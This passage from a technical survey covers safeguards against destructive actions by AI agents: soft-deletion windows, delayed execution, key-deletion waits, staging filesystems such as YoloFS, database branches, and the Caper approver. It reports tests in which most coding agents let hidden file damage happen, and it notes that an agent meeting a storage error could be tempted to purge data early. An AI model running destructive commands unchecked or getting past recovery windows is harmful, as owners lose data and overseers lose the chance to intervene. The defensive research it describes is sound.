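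Atlassian had backups, and it reports that no customer lost more than five minutes of data, but some customers waited up to 14 days for their sites. Atlassian could restore a single site or a whole system, but it had never automated restoring hundreds of sites to databases that other customers were still using. Its first method created new sites with new identification numbers, which took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch. Engineers then found a way to recreate the deleted records under their old numbers, which cut more than half of the steps and reduced the time to about 12 hours per site. The script had also erased customers' contact details and the web addresses they needed to request support.

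If the script had only marked the sites as deleted, the wrong numbers would still have locked out 775 customers. But the records, old numbers and contact details would have remained in place, and Atlassian could have avoided most of the rebuilding. Even a short recovery window would have been enough, because the first customer complained eight minutes after the script started, while it was still deleting other sites, and Atlassian had identified the cause by 08:53.

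Atlassian promised to make soft deletion universal, to try each bulk deletion on its own sites first and to test the restoration beforehand. Its November update (Atlassian, 2022) described a new control that would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it and alert the site's administrators. The company had also reduced the number of internal services that could delete anything. Because customers can't open a suspended site, anyone who needs it has a reason to complain while the data still exists.

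### How long the window should be

Existing windows vary enormously. NetApp, a maker of storage systems, keeps a deleted volume for at least 12 hours by default, and Google lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common choices. The right length depends on how long people take to notice a mistake. Suppose that this time follows an exponential distribution with mean *τ*, so that in every hour there is the same chance that somebody notices, however long the data has been missing. With a window of length *W*, the chance that nobody notices before the purge is

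*P*(loss) = e^(−*W*/*τ*).

For a window of 48 hours and a mean of 24, this is e^(−2), or 13.5%. The result is very sensitive to the mean.

| Window | Chance of loss, mean of one day | Chance of loss, mean of one week |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 60.7% | 93.1% |
| 48 hours | 13.5% | 75.1% |
| 14 days | Below 0.001% | 13.5% |
| 60 days | Practically zero | 0.02% |

The chance of loss depends only on the ratio of the window *W* to the mean time to notice *τ*, so halving *τ* helps as much as doubling *W*. To reduce that chance to *ε*, the window must be *τ* ln(1/*ε*), or about 4.6*τ* for a 1% chance.

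An owner who notices the deletion may still have to find someone with the power to stop the purge. If this takes *r* hours, the owner must notice within the first *W* − *r* hours of the window. A delay of 30 hours, which is less than Crane waited for an answer, would raise the chance of loss in the 48-hour example from 13.5% to 47%. A link that lets the owner cancel the deletion directly avoids most of that delay.

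The exponential distribution is convenient but not very realistic. People check their systems on working days, so a 48-hour window that opens on Friday evening closes on Sunday evening, before anyone checks. Other data follows a monthly routine. Suppose a company opens a table once every 30 days, and the table is deleted at a random time in between. A 48-hour window will expire before the company next opens the table 93% of the time, whereas a 30-day window is always long enough, provided that someone can restore the table promptly. The window should therefore be longer than the longest normal gap between uses of the data.

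No window helps people who never notice. If they make up a share *q* of all cases, the formula becomes

*P*(loss) = *q* + (1 − *q*) e^(−*W*/*τ*).

As the window grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the chance of loss approaches *q*. In Zhong and colleagues' reports, 8% of users never noticed the harm, though most of those cases involved stolen credentials. If we use 8% for *q* as an illustration, with a mean of one day, a 48-hour window gives a 20.5% chance of loss, while a 14-day window and a ten-year window both give 8.0%.

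Some owners leave a project unattended for months. In *Postgres and Redis volumes deleted from an active project* (2026), a Railway customer returned in August to a project left idle since about February and found its volumes gone, including the only copy of a database. The customer didn't remember deleting them, and the cause is unclear. In *Deleted data*, willykleitinho had taken a few months off and forgotten the date when two volumes were due to be deleted. A day after posting, willykleitinho was told they were "gone for good".

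Slow deletions cause a similar problem, because each record has its own purge date. If a faulty program deletes records at a steady rate for three weeks before anyone notices, a 48-hour window saves only the records deleted in the last two days, and about 90% are already lost. Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries and found that the hardest involved gradual deletion or corruption discovered weeks to months after the fault began. It also found that most data problems are noticed within 60 days, and sees little reason to keep soft-deleted data for longer.

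Automatic checks can reduce both *q* and *τ*, since they do not depend on a user noticing the loss. Gmail's developers run programs, mostly daily, that check stored data for inconsistencies, and they expect to find a new fault within 24 hours. These checks use a significant part of Gmail's computing power. They also require a specification of correct data, which is difficult to provide when an agent deletes records that a user might plausibly have wanted to delete.

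### Overwriting, storage costs and purge rights

Soft deletion intercepts requests to delete data, so it does not catch an agent overwriting data. IAPP's *Data retention in a distributed system* notes that changing a telephone number in an address book amounts to deleting the old number and adding a new one.

Railway's fix still allowed this kind of loss. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help on 7 May 2026 after accidentally replacing a production volume. The user was told that a deleted volume could be restored for 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" for a volume that had been wiped and reused. Even a system that keeps old versions can fail. Google warns that some programs remove an item's entire version history when a user deletes the item.

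Keeping deleted data also costs money. A system that deletes one terabyte a day needs 30 terabytes of extra space for a 30-day window. This is wasteful for temporary files that a program can create again, so operators often give them a shorter window or none. An agent may then lose something valuable that somebody has stored among the temporary files.

Soft-deleted data still takes up storage, which gives people a reason to purge it early. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, an anonymous Railway customer had deleted a service and wanted to install it again. The old volume still counted towards the account's storage limit, so Railway refused the new installation. The customer asked how to force the deletion and learned that customers could not do so during the 48-hour grace period.

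That refusal was inconvenient, but it makes the window reliable. If the credential that deletes a volume could also purge it, an agent could destroy the data with two calls instead of one, and an agent that met the same storage error would have an apparent reason to make the second call. A separate credential should therefore hold the right to purge, along with the rights to shorten the window and to change a purge date, which have the same effect as purging. Permission to restore can usually be broader, because a mistaken restoration rarely destroys anything.

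### When the law requires erasure

Sometimes an organisation has to destroy data that soft deletion would keep. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the "right to erasure" or "right to be forgotten", lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data "without undue delay" on certain grounds. These include the organisation no longer needing the data and the person withdrawing consent. The right has exceptions, including for data that another law requires the organisation to keep.

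The regulation does not specify how many hours or days erasure may take, so it does not plainly forbid a short recovery window. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to respond to a request within one month. It accepts that data may remain in backups until newer copies overwrite it, provided that the organisation puts the data "beyond use" and tells the person what will happen to it. This guidance concerns backups, but a hidden record in a working database is harder to defend if support staff can still open it.

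European regulators have not settled how long organisations may keep soft-deleted personal data either. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), presents the findings of 32 data protection authorities, based on answers from 764 organisations. Half of the authorities had concerns about erasure from backups, and the EDPB, which coordinates them, is considering further guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups. One organisation moved personal data to a separate system that employees could not open and erased it a month later. The EDPB calls this an interesting solution, which is encouraging for soft deletion, but it has not ruled that a month is always acceptable.

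Organisations therefore need a way to purge personal data early, but Atlassian's permanent mode shows the danger of offering permanent deletion as an option in an everyday script. A safer design gives legal erasure its own process and credential, limits it to the records of the person who made the request, and keeps agents on ordinary soft deletion with the full recovery window. The organisation must also keep track of erasure requests, as the EDPB advises, so that staff can remove the data again after restoring a system from an old backup.

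## Delayed execution

Delayed execution means that a system accepts an action now and carries it out later, and that somebody can cancel it in between. If they cancel in time, there is usually nothing to restore or compensate for. Soft deletion hides data immediately and postpones only its destruction, but many dangerous actions, such as making a payment or putting a new program rule into force, have no such halfway state. For these, a system can postpone the whole action.

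A useful delay has four parts: a queue that holds the action, a notice to someone other than the actor, that person's right to cancel, and a clock the actor cannot change. Each has been missing from some real systems.

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, had no queue for its most powerful commands. Any two of the five signers on its Security Council could hand over control of the platform. According to QuillAudits, a company that examines blockchain software, an attacker obtained two signatures by deception. The attacker gathered them days in advance, using a Solana feature that stops signed transactions from expiring. On 1 April 2026, one transaction created the proposal with the first approval, and one second later another added the remaining approval and transferred control. The days between signing and execution gave no protection, because the proposal became public only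 one second before it took effect. Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (2026) reports a loss of $280 million.

A system can queue an action without notifying anyone. Amazon Web Services (AWS) makes customers wait before it deletes an encryption key, but customers who want a warning that a program still needs the key must set up the alarm themselves, as AWS's *Create an alarm that detects use of a KMS key pending deletion* explains. A notice about an AI agent's action may also reach only that agent if it goes to an inbox the agent manages.

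ENS gives Ethereum accounts readable names and lets holders of its token vote on changes. Approved changes waited in a queue, but the right to cancel them was a weak point. A cancellation had to go through the same process as a malicious proposal, so an attacker with enough votes to pass the proposal could presumably defeat the cancellation too. The remedy was a small council that could cancel queued proposals but not start or alter them. ENS had earlier proposed that anyone could revoke this power after two years.

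A flaw in a widely used program by OpenZeppelin, a company that writes and audits blockchain software, let commands bypass the waiting period. The program ran each batch of commands before checking that the period had passed, so a batch could set the delay to zero and then pass the check. OpenZeppelin added a check before the batch starts, according to its *TimelockController Vulnerability Post-mortem*.

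### Encryption keys

A single call that deletes an encryption key can make every copy of the data encrypted with that key unreadable, including backups at other sites. Extra copies help only if some of them use a different key. Cloud providers therefore impose waiting periods on key deletion, and the AWS and Microsoft documentation gives the current rules.

| | AWS Key Management Service | Azure Key Vault |
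|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | 7 to 30 days | 7 to 90 days |
| Default | 30 days | 90 days |
| Who chooses it | Whoever schedules the deletion | Whoever creates the vault; nobody can change it later |
| Key usable during the wait | No | No |
| Earlier destruction | Not possible | Possible with a separate permission, unless purge protection is on |
| If nobody acts | The key is destroyed | The key is destroyed |

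Azure's longer period offers less protection than it seems to, because purge protection is off by default. Soft deletion has been compulsory for all Azure key vaults since February 2025, as the security company Trend Micro notes, but without purge protection, an agent with permission to both delete and purge keys can purge a key immediately after deleting it. When purge protection is on, neither administrators nor Microsoft can override the wait, according to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection*. Recovery is also incomplete, because the owner of a recovered vault has to recreate its access roles and event subscriptions by hand.

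AWS does not let anyone permanently delete a key before its waiting period ends, but whoever schedules the deletion can choose a wait as short as seven days unless the customer sets a higher minimum. Scheduling a deletion and cancelling one are separate permissions. AWS's *Control access to key deletion* shows that administrators typically hold both, so a customer who wants an agent to have neither must configure its permissions that way.

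Both services disable the key as soon as the wait begins. This tests who still needs the key, much like Atlassian's suspended sites, but it can miss a disk in constant use. AWS encrypts each disk with a data key, and encrypts the data key with the customer's main key. When a server connects to the disk, AWS uses the main key once to unlock the data key, which then stays in the server's hardware. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* confirms that disabling the main key has no immediate effect on such a disk. The disk could run normally for all 30 days without setting off an alarm, then become permanently unreadable at the next restart that needs the main key.

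In June 2026 AWS described a new control that blocks the deletion of a key if anyone has used it within a chosen period, such as 365 days. The control could still allow the deletion of a key needed by a disk that has stayed connected for longer than that. AWS therefore tells customers to look for disks and snapshots that depend on a key, regardless of when it was last used, and when in doubt to disable the key instead, which they can reverse at any time.

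Some keys come in pairs, with a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and a private key that decrypts it. Outsiders who hold the public key are not notified of the deletion, so they can keep encrypting messages without seeing an error, even though nobody will be able to read them.

### Time locks and The DAO

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. Completed transactions are normally final, so developers often add a time lock, which makes powerful commands wait in public view for a minimum period before they run. OpenZeppelin (2019) reviewed a plan to do this for Compound, a lending platform. Administrators would have to give at least two days' warning of every change, and users who distrusted a change could withdraw their money first. A time lock can thus protect users who have no right to cancel a change, as long as they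 can withdraw before it takes effect.

On 17 June 2016, an attacker exploited a bug in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum. The bug let the same withdrawal repeat many times within one transaction. The money went into a "child DAO", a copy of the fund with its own waiting period. Ethereum's co-founder, Buterin (2016), announced in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* that the attacker could not withdraw the money for about 27 days.

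The fund's developers designed this delay to make leaving difficult for everybody, not to stop thieves. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) explains that an honest investor also had to move into a child DAO, wait 27 days, and then wait another 34 to get the money out. Each child DAO ran the same faulty code, and replacing it took at least seven days, so the attacker could in principle have followed investors into their child DAOs and robbed them there.

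The delay gave everyone time to respond, but nobody had the right to cancel. A group of friendly hackers took some of the money back by exploiting the bug themselves. To recover the rest, Ethereum's developers had to persuade most of the people running the network to change the ledger (Fortune, 2016). Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (20 July 2016) that the change had moved about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, into a contract that repaid investors.

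That was 33 days after the attack, so the 27 days had already passed. By Hacking Distributed's figures, the money was still recoverable only because of the further wait of 34 days. The rescue succeeded, but it was contested, and it depended on a community willing to override its own rules. A company whose agent sends cryptocurrency to a wrong address cannot expect a similar rescue.

### Holds on payments

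Banks can hold payments more easily, because they control the accounts. In the United Kingdom, a bank must normally deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. If the bank has by then found reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* allow it to hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order, while it makes enquiries. It must tell the payer about the delay and the reasons for it, unless another law forbids this.

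US brokers may get a similar power. FINRA, which regulates them, filed a proposal on 13 August 2026 to allow holds of up to 10 business days when a firm reasonably believes that a customer of any age is the victim of fraud. An existing rule allows holds of up to 55 business days for older and vulnerable customers, and FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* proposed extending that limit to 145.

These rules apply only when the bank or broker suspects fraud, so they do little about honest mistakes, such as a customer's own agent paying the wrong supplier.

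Singapore's rule depends on the pattern of payments instead. Since 15 October 2025, its major banks have monitored accounts holding at least S$50,000. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 Oct 2025* says that if a payment would bring withdrawals within 24 hours to more than half the balance, the bank either rejects that payment and all later ones or holds them for 24 hours. At the end of the hold, the bank releases the payment unless the customer has cancelled it. Customers cannot opt out, according to *Safety and Security*, a page from OCBC, one of the banks.

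Suppose an agent with access to S$60,000 mistakenly pays out S$20,000 and then S$15,000. Together these exceed half the balance, so the bank stops the second payment, but the first has already gone through. Splitting a large transfer into small ones would not avoid the rule, since it applies to the total. But the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs on banks enhanced fraud surveillance safeguards against rapid account draining* (2025) lists exemptions for recurring payments and for bills from recognised organisations, so an agent's payment of a wrong bill could be exempt.

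### When waiting does harm

Delays can inconvenience users even when nothing is wrong. Fintech News Singapore reports that one newspaper reader objected to holds on transfers to a customer's own account at another bank, and a second asked banks not to slow down genuine payments. The banks and the regulator replied that they were still refining the measure.

Urgent repairs are a harder case for delayed execution. In 2021 an update to Compound contained a bug that paid some users far too many COMP tokens. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody had a control to switch off the payments and that any change required a seven-day process. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* quotes his worst-case estimate of 280,000 tokens. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* gives a higher total and reports that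 the time lock that delayed the repair was there to keep out malicious code. The repair took effect on 8 October, according to *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021).

OpenZeppelin had warned in its review two years earlier that a delay would also prevent honest administrators from responding to a critical bug. The review described a separate "pause guardian" who could suspend certain functions, but the guardian's powers evidently did not extend to the token payments. It is still a good principle to allow immediate pauses while delaying changes.

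Delayed execution suits agents well because an urgent action often has a reversible form. An agent that discovers a leaked encryption key can disable it now and schedule its deletion for later. An agent that finds a server running out of control can stop it without erasing the disk. Pausing a hospital's service or a payment system can still do serious damage, so the right to pause needs limits too.

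Some emergencies can be resolved only by making a change. In May 2026 the security council of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, repaired a flaw in its time lock. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) records that the council received notice on 22 May and completed the repair about 66 hours later, on 24 May. An emergency route like this is valuable, but it also bypasses the delay. Drift lost control of its platform through a council whose decisions took effect immediately.

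### Unread notices and full queues

A notice helps only if someone reads it and acts. *Legitimate Overrides*, a 2026 dataset on blockchain emergencies, records 705 thefts and other exploits with losses of $78.81 billion, and 137 documented interventions that prevented losses of $2.51 billion. Successful intervention seems to be the exception, although many of these systems may have had no delay, or nobody authorized to intervene.

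The window formula for soft deletion applies here too, since an action goes ahead if nobody notices it in time. But the formula assumes that people have time to examine whatever they notice. Suppose agents queue *λ* actions a day and the reviewers can examine *μ*. During a window of *W* days, *λW* actions arrive and the reviewers get through *μW*. When *μ* is smaller than *λ*, the share they examine in the long run is

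*μW* / *λW* = *μ*/*λ*.

The share of actions a reviewer can check does not depend on the length of the delay window. If agents queue 1,000 actions a day and each takes two minutes to check, a reviewer with two hours a day can examine 60 of them, or 6%. The other 94% execute without review, whether the window lasts a day or a month. A longer window gives a busy reviewer more time to find a particular action, but checking it leaves less time to check others.

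The remedy is to queue fewer actions or sort them well. Singapore's banks hold only transfers that cross a threshold, and most customers will rarely have one held. For agents, the system could sort actions by reversibility class and, if the labels are right, queue only the few it can't undo.

### Delay compared with approval

Prior approval looks similar to delay, but the two treat silence in opposite ways. If nobody responds, a delayed action proceeds and an action awaiting approval stays blocked. Let *a* be the chance that somebody reviews an action in time, and *e* the chance that a reviewer mistakenly lets a harmful action through. The chance that a harmful action takes effect is then

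delay: 1 − *a*(1 − *e*)
approval: *ae*.

The difference is 1 − *a*, the chance that nobody looks. With *a* at 90% and *e* at 5%, delay lets through 14.5% of harmful actions, while approval lets through 4.5%. But approval blocks 10% of legitimate actions until somebody answers.

Which is better depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the share of actions that are harmful, *H* the loss from one of them, and *B* the cost of blocking a legitimate action. Compared with approval, delay adds an expected loss of *p*(1 − *a*)*H* per action and saves (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*B*. The factor 1 − *a* appears in both, so approval is better whenever

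*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

If one action in a thousand is harmful and blocking a legitimate one costs $20, requiring approval is worthwhile when a harmful action would cause a loss of more than about $20,000. This comparison leaves out the cost of making every legitimate action wait, which counts against delay. It also assumes that reviewers are equally careful under both systems, but people who face constant requests for approval may stop reading them.

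Based on this comparison, delay seems better suited to routine actions with moderate stakes, and approval to actions that could ruin the owner. The usual rule for encryption keys therefore seems questionable, because a key scheduled for deletion is permanently destroyed if nobody cancels. A customer can reverse that default by disabling the key and requiring someone's approval before anyone schedules its deletion.

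An organisation can also require both approval and a delay, as Compound does by putting changes through a vote and then a time lock. If the two reviews were independent, with the same *a* and *e* as before, only about 0.65% of harmful actions would get past both. The reviews are rarely independent, because a reviewer who has approved an action has little reason to cancel it the next day. The right to cancel is therefore more useful if it belongs to someone who took no part in the approval.

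## Staging changes and taking snapshots

A reviewer needs to know what an action will do before approving it, and the text of a command often doesn't reveal this. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for deleting a program's old build files and rebuilding the program. The command follows instructions stored in the project, so a reviewer who reads only the command cannot tell whether it will delete only files that the computer can regenerate or the source code and its history.

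In staging, the agent runs the command, and the system holds the resulting changes apart from the real files until someone else applies (commits) or discards them. Unlike a staging environment, which has its own test data, staging lets the agent work on what looks like the real data, so a mistake that depends on that data shows up before it does any damage.

Staging usually goes together with snapshots, which are saved states of a system that someone can restore. Staging protects the real files from everything the agent does in a session, and snapshots let the agent or the user undo a single step without throwing away the rest.

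Copying a whole disk for every task would take too long, so most of these systems use copy-on-write. The agent's version shares all its data with the original at first, and the system copies an item only when the agent changes it.

### How YoloFS works

YoloFS, the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built, runs inside the Linux kernel, between the agent and the disk. Every command from the agent can access the disk only through YoloFS, so a script or compiled program cannot bypass it to reach the real files.

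YoloFS keeps the agent's changes in three places. The flat file store is a folder that holds the contents of every file the agent has created or changed, each under a number instead of a name. The override tree records where the contents of each changed path are now: in a numbered file in the store, at a location on the real disk, or nowhere if the agent has deleted the path. Paths missing from the tree are unchanged. The journal lists every change to the tree, including where the path's contents were before. YoloFS adds new records to the end of the journal and never rewrites old ones.

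Suppose a folder holds three files, plan.txt, video.mp4 and old.txt, and the agent changes all of them.

| Agent's action | Change to the override tree | Record in the journal |
|---|---|---|
| Writes new text in plan.txt | plan.txt leads to stored file 1 | Staged plan.txt as file 1; it was the real plan.txt |
| Renames video.mp4 to film.mp4 | film.mp4 leads to the real video.mp4; video.mp4 leads to nothing | Renamed video.mp4 to film.mp4; film.mp4 did not exist |
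| Deletes old.txt | old.txt leads to nothing | Deleted old.txt; it was the real old.txt |

The agent now sees two files, the new plan.txt and film.mp4, while the real disk still has the original three. Renaming the video changed only the tree, so it copied no data, however large the file is.

At the end of the session, the user sees a list of the net changes. If the user commits them, YoloFS replaces the real plan.txt with stored file 1, renames the real video and deletes the real old.txt. If the user aborts, YoloFS empties the store, the tree and the journal, and the real files stay as they were. The user can also leave the changes staged and decide later. The agent can't do any of this, because the kernel rejects commit requests from any program running inside the agent's view of the disk.

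YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command by default, adding a marker to the journal. If the agent edits plan.txt again after a marker, YoloFS saves the new version as a separate file and keeps file 1. The records between two markers show what one command did, and the agent receives a summary of them. To return to an earlier state, YoloFS replays the journal records that led to it and rebuilds the override tree. Zhong and colleagues call this "travel". Travel leaves the abandoned records in the journal, so the agent can go forward again if going back was a mistake, and the user can see what the agent tried.

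Normal file operations use only the current tree, so they don't slow down as snapshots accumulate. In a test of developing and building the Linux kernel, YoloFS ran as fast as an ordinary filesystem, except that it took an extra 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files.

### Tests of YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command also does hidden damage. In one task, a linter (a program that checks code for faults) deletes source files. The damaging instructions were in a readable script in some tasks and in a chain of scripts or a compiled program in others. They tested Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS, and gave it no hint to look for damage.

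With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and went back to the previous snapshot in 8 of the 11 tasks. After the linter ran, for example, it said that deleting files "seems unusual for a linting tool". In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage because the damage looked like part of the job. For example, it thought it was normal for a deployment script to copy the source code to a new folder and then delete the original. The real files were still intact in all three cases, and a user could have rejected the changes.

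Without YoloFS, the same agent let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it took the compiled program apart and asked the user before running it. GitHub's Copilot, with the same model, also failed in 10. Google's Gemini CLI, with Gemini 3 Flash, failed in nine and could not run the command in the other two. OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.3-Codex, asked each time for permission to run the command outside its sandbox, a restricted area for running programs. Codex named the command in its requests but not the damage, so Zhong and colleagues counted them as neither successes nor failures.

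These results are encouraging, but they come from a small and easy test. Eight successes in 11 are compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere between about 43% and 90%. The researchers deliberately used projects of 10 to 41 lines of code so that unexpected changes would be easier to find. In a project with thousands of files, one wrong deletion could be hard to spot among hundreds of legitimate changes. In the three remaining cases, a user could have rejected the damage, but nobody acted as the reviewing user, so the test didn't show whether one would.

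A larger test covered 112 routine tasks, each with a single operation such as reading, copying or deleting a file. It measured how often the agent succeeded and how often it had to stop and wait for the user to respond.

| Agent | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code alone | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
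| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS interrupted the user less often than Claude Code alone because it did not prompt for changes inside the project, which the user could still undo. It prompted before the agent used files outside the project, because staging cannot undo the reading of a secret. The number of interruptions excludes the review at the end of a session, where the user now does part of the work. This is still an improvement if the user makes one informed decision at the end instead of many uninformed ones during the session.

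### Git and other filesystems

Many developers already use Git to recover from an agent's mistakes, and it works well for the files it tracks. But it tracks only the project files that the developer has selected. Developers usually leave out large files and files with passwords, and Git doesn't record changes elsewhere on the computer. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, where an agent can delete it. Some coding agents have their own undo function, with similar gaps. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) points out that Claude Code saves earlier versions of individual files but misses changes made by shell commands, such as package installations.

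Versioning filesystems such as ZFS and Btrfs can take a snapshot of a whole folder tree, capturing changes made by any program. The snapshot mixes the agent's changes with everyone else's, so restoring it can erase later work, as restoring a whole file did in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. Restoring a ZFS snapshot also discards everything that came after it, including the evidence of what went wrong. Both filesystems can give an agent a separate writable clone, but neither has a built-in command to apply the clone's changes to the original. Each also uses its own disk format, so a user with a different filesystem must move the data first.

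Overlay filesystems come closer to staging. Linux's OverlayFS stores all the agent's changes in a writable layer on top of the original files, which stay unchanged. It has no built-in command to commit these changes to the original files. Renaming a file makes OverlayFS copy the whole file into the writable layer, which is slow for a large video. Because the layer combines the effects of all commands, the system needs a new layer for each command to undo them one at a time. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots.

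Wang and Zheng's own filesystem, BranchFS, adds the missing commit command. It is designed for agents that try several solutions at once. Each attempt gets its own branch, an isolated version of the files, and the first to succeed commits its changes and invalidates the others. Until then, the original files are read-only, which prevents conflicts but also keeps the user from editing them. Creating a branch takes less than 350 microseconds, and failed attempts are easy to discard. However, BranchFS doesn't require a separate reviewer for the successful attempt. The agent's software can commit a branch automatically, for example when the code passes its tests, and a harmful change can pass those tests too.

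### Database branches

Agents change databases as well as files. A database transaction already holds changes until someone commits them, but long transactions burden the database, and nobody can save one under a name and examine it the next day.

Some newer databases offer branches for staging changes. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) defines a branch as a named, isolated version of a database that can change independently while sharing as much unchanged data as possible with its parent. In an example from the paper, an agent adds loyalty tiers to a shop's customer records. The agent creates a branch and adds a column for the tier, then creates a second branch from the first and fills in the column. Tests show that nearly every customer is in the lowest tier, so the agent abandons the second branch, starts another from the first, and tries new thresholds. When the tests pass,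 it merges that branch into the main database and deletes the others.

Neon, a cloud database, can create branches but cannot compare or merge them. It creates a branch by marking a point in the database's log of changes, and rebuilds data from the log as the branch needs it. Reviewers have no built-in list of differences, and someone who approves the result must make the same changes again on the main database. Dolt, which stores its tables much as Git stores files, can both compare and merge branches.

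Branching can also be slow. Ang and colleagues found that Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one, but Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that Neon completed 3% of a 1,000-step search because it limits the number of simultaneous branches, and that a version of Dolt completed 17% before a two-hour time limit.

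Demand for branches is growing. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as humans did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. But an agent that needs only protection from its own mistakes can manage with one branch per task, so the failures in very large searches have little bearing on safety. It matters more that the BranchBench tests involved no other users, so they don't show how well a merge works when customers have been changing the main database all day.

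### Approval based on observed effects

YoloFS shows an agent what its command has done and relies on the agent to notice damage, with the user as the final check. Wu and colleagues built a system, Caper, that gives this job to a separate AI model before each command takes effect. The agent works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files. For every command, Caper goes through the following steps:

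1. It takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command with the network disconnected, records what the command does and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It reduces the record to a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any reading of protected data. For small text files, the report includes the old and new contents.
4. A model called the approver compares the report with the user's request and either allows or blocks the command.
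5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the new state and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The median report is 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full record. In one test, the user asked for a database migration, a change to the way a database is organised. The agent's command would also have deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the legitimate part of the migration. Claude Code's automatic approval system, which checks the conversation and the command, had approved the same command.

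Wu and colleagues expanded Zhong and colleagues' set of hidden-damage tasks to 102 and gave each task a harmless version, with the same request and command but no damaging code. A good approver should block the command in the damaging task and allow it in the harmless one. They also used SABER, a set of 682 tasks covering a wider range of harms, including leaks of secret data. GLM-5.3-Flash was the agent in all the runs below, and GPT-5.6 Luna was the approver for Caper and for Claude Code's automatic system.

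| System | Harm in hidden-damage tasks | Harmless twins blocked | Harm in SABER tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | Not applicable | 19.7% |
| Claude Code's automatic approval | 62.7% | 3.9% | 14.8% |
| YoloFS, before any user review | 35.3% | Not applicable | 21.2% |
| Caper as an add-on to Claude Code | 6.9% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% | 6.7% |

Caper's most distinctive advantage was avoiding false alarms. When the approver had the conversation and the command but no report, the harm rate was 17.6%, and the approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When a model predicted the command's effects from the code instead of observing them, the harm rate fell to 3.9%, below Caper's, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. A developer would probably soon switch off a system that blocks most harmless commands of this kind.

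Any review of staged changes should also show the contents of changed files, not just their names. When the report left out the old and new text of these files, the number of harmful results in the 51 overwriting tasks rose from 3 to 10. The number in the deletion tasks barely changed, going from 5 to 4. A missing file is obvious in a list, whereas an overwritten one appears only as a file whose size has changed.

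Good evidence does not fully make up for a weak approver. With a weaker model as the approver, adding the report reduced the share of blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Caper also lowered the share of SABER tasks that the agent safely completed, from 57.4% without any approval to 48.6%, because more tasks ended in a refusal or a question to the user. The snapshot and recording add about half a second to an allowed command, and the approver typically takes another three seconds.

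For this comparison, Wu and colleagues recreated the parts of YoloFS that the agent uses, left out its permission requests, and judged the staged files before a user could reject anything. The YoloFS results therefore measure how well a weaker agent corrects itself, not how much damage would reach the real disk. In the hidden-damage tasks, the agent went back to a snapshot at least once in 66 of the 102 runs, and only three of those runs ended in harm. It never went back in the other 36, and 33 of them ended in harm. An agent that notices damage can nearly always repair it with snapshots, so most of the remaining harm comes from failing to notice it. On SABER, the small difference between YoloFS and no approval is within the margin of error.

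### Agents that undo their own work

Some agents change the real system and then undo what fails. STRATUS, by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), is a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services without human help. One agent makes the repairs and another can undo them. STRATUS measures how bad the state *s* of the service is with

*μ*(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|,

where |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service guarantees and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w* set the importance of each. The repair agent may run up to 20 commands in one attempt. If the service has not crashed and *μ* is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest.

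Chen and colleagues prove that, between attempts, the service is never worse than when STRATUS began, as measured by *μ*. The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that every undo is exact. To make the second assumption plausible, STRATUS rejects actions it cannot undo or replaces them with safer ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues admit that their rules may miss some destructive actions and that perfect undo is still difficult in a complex cloud system.

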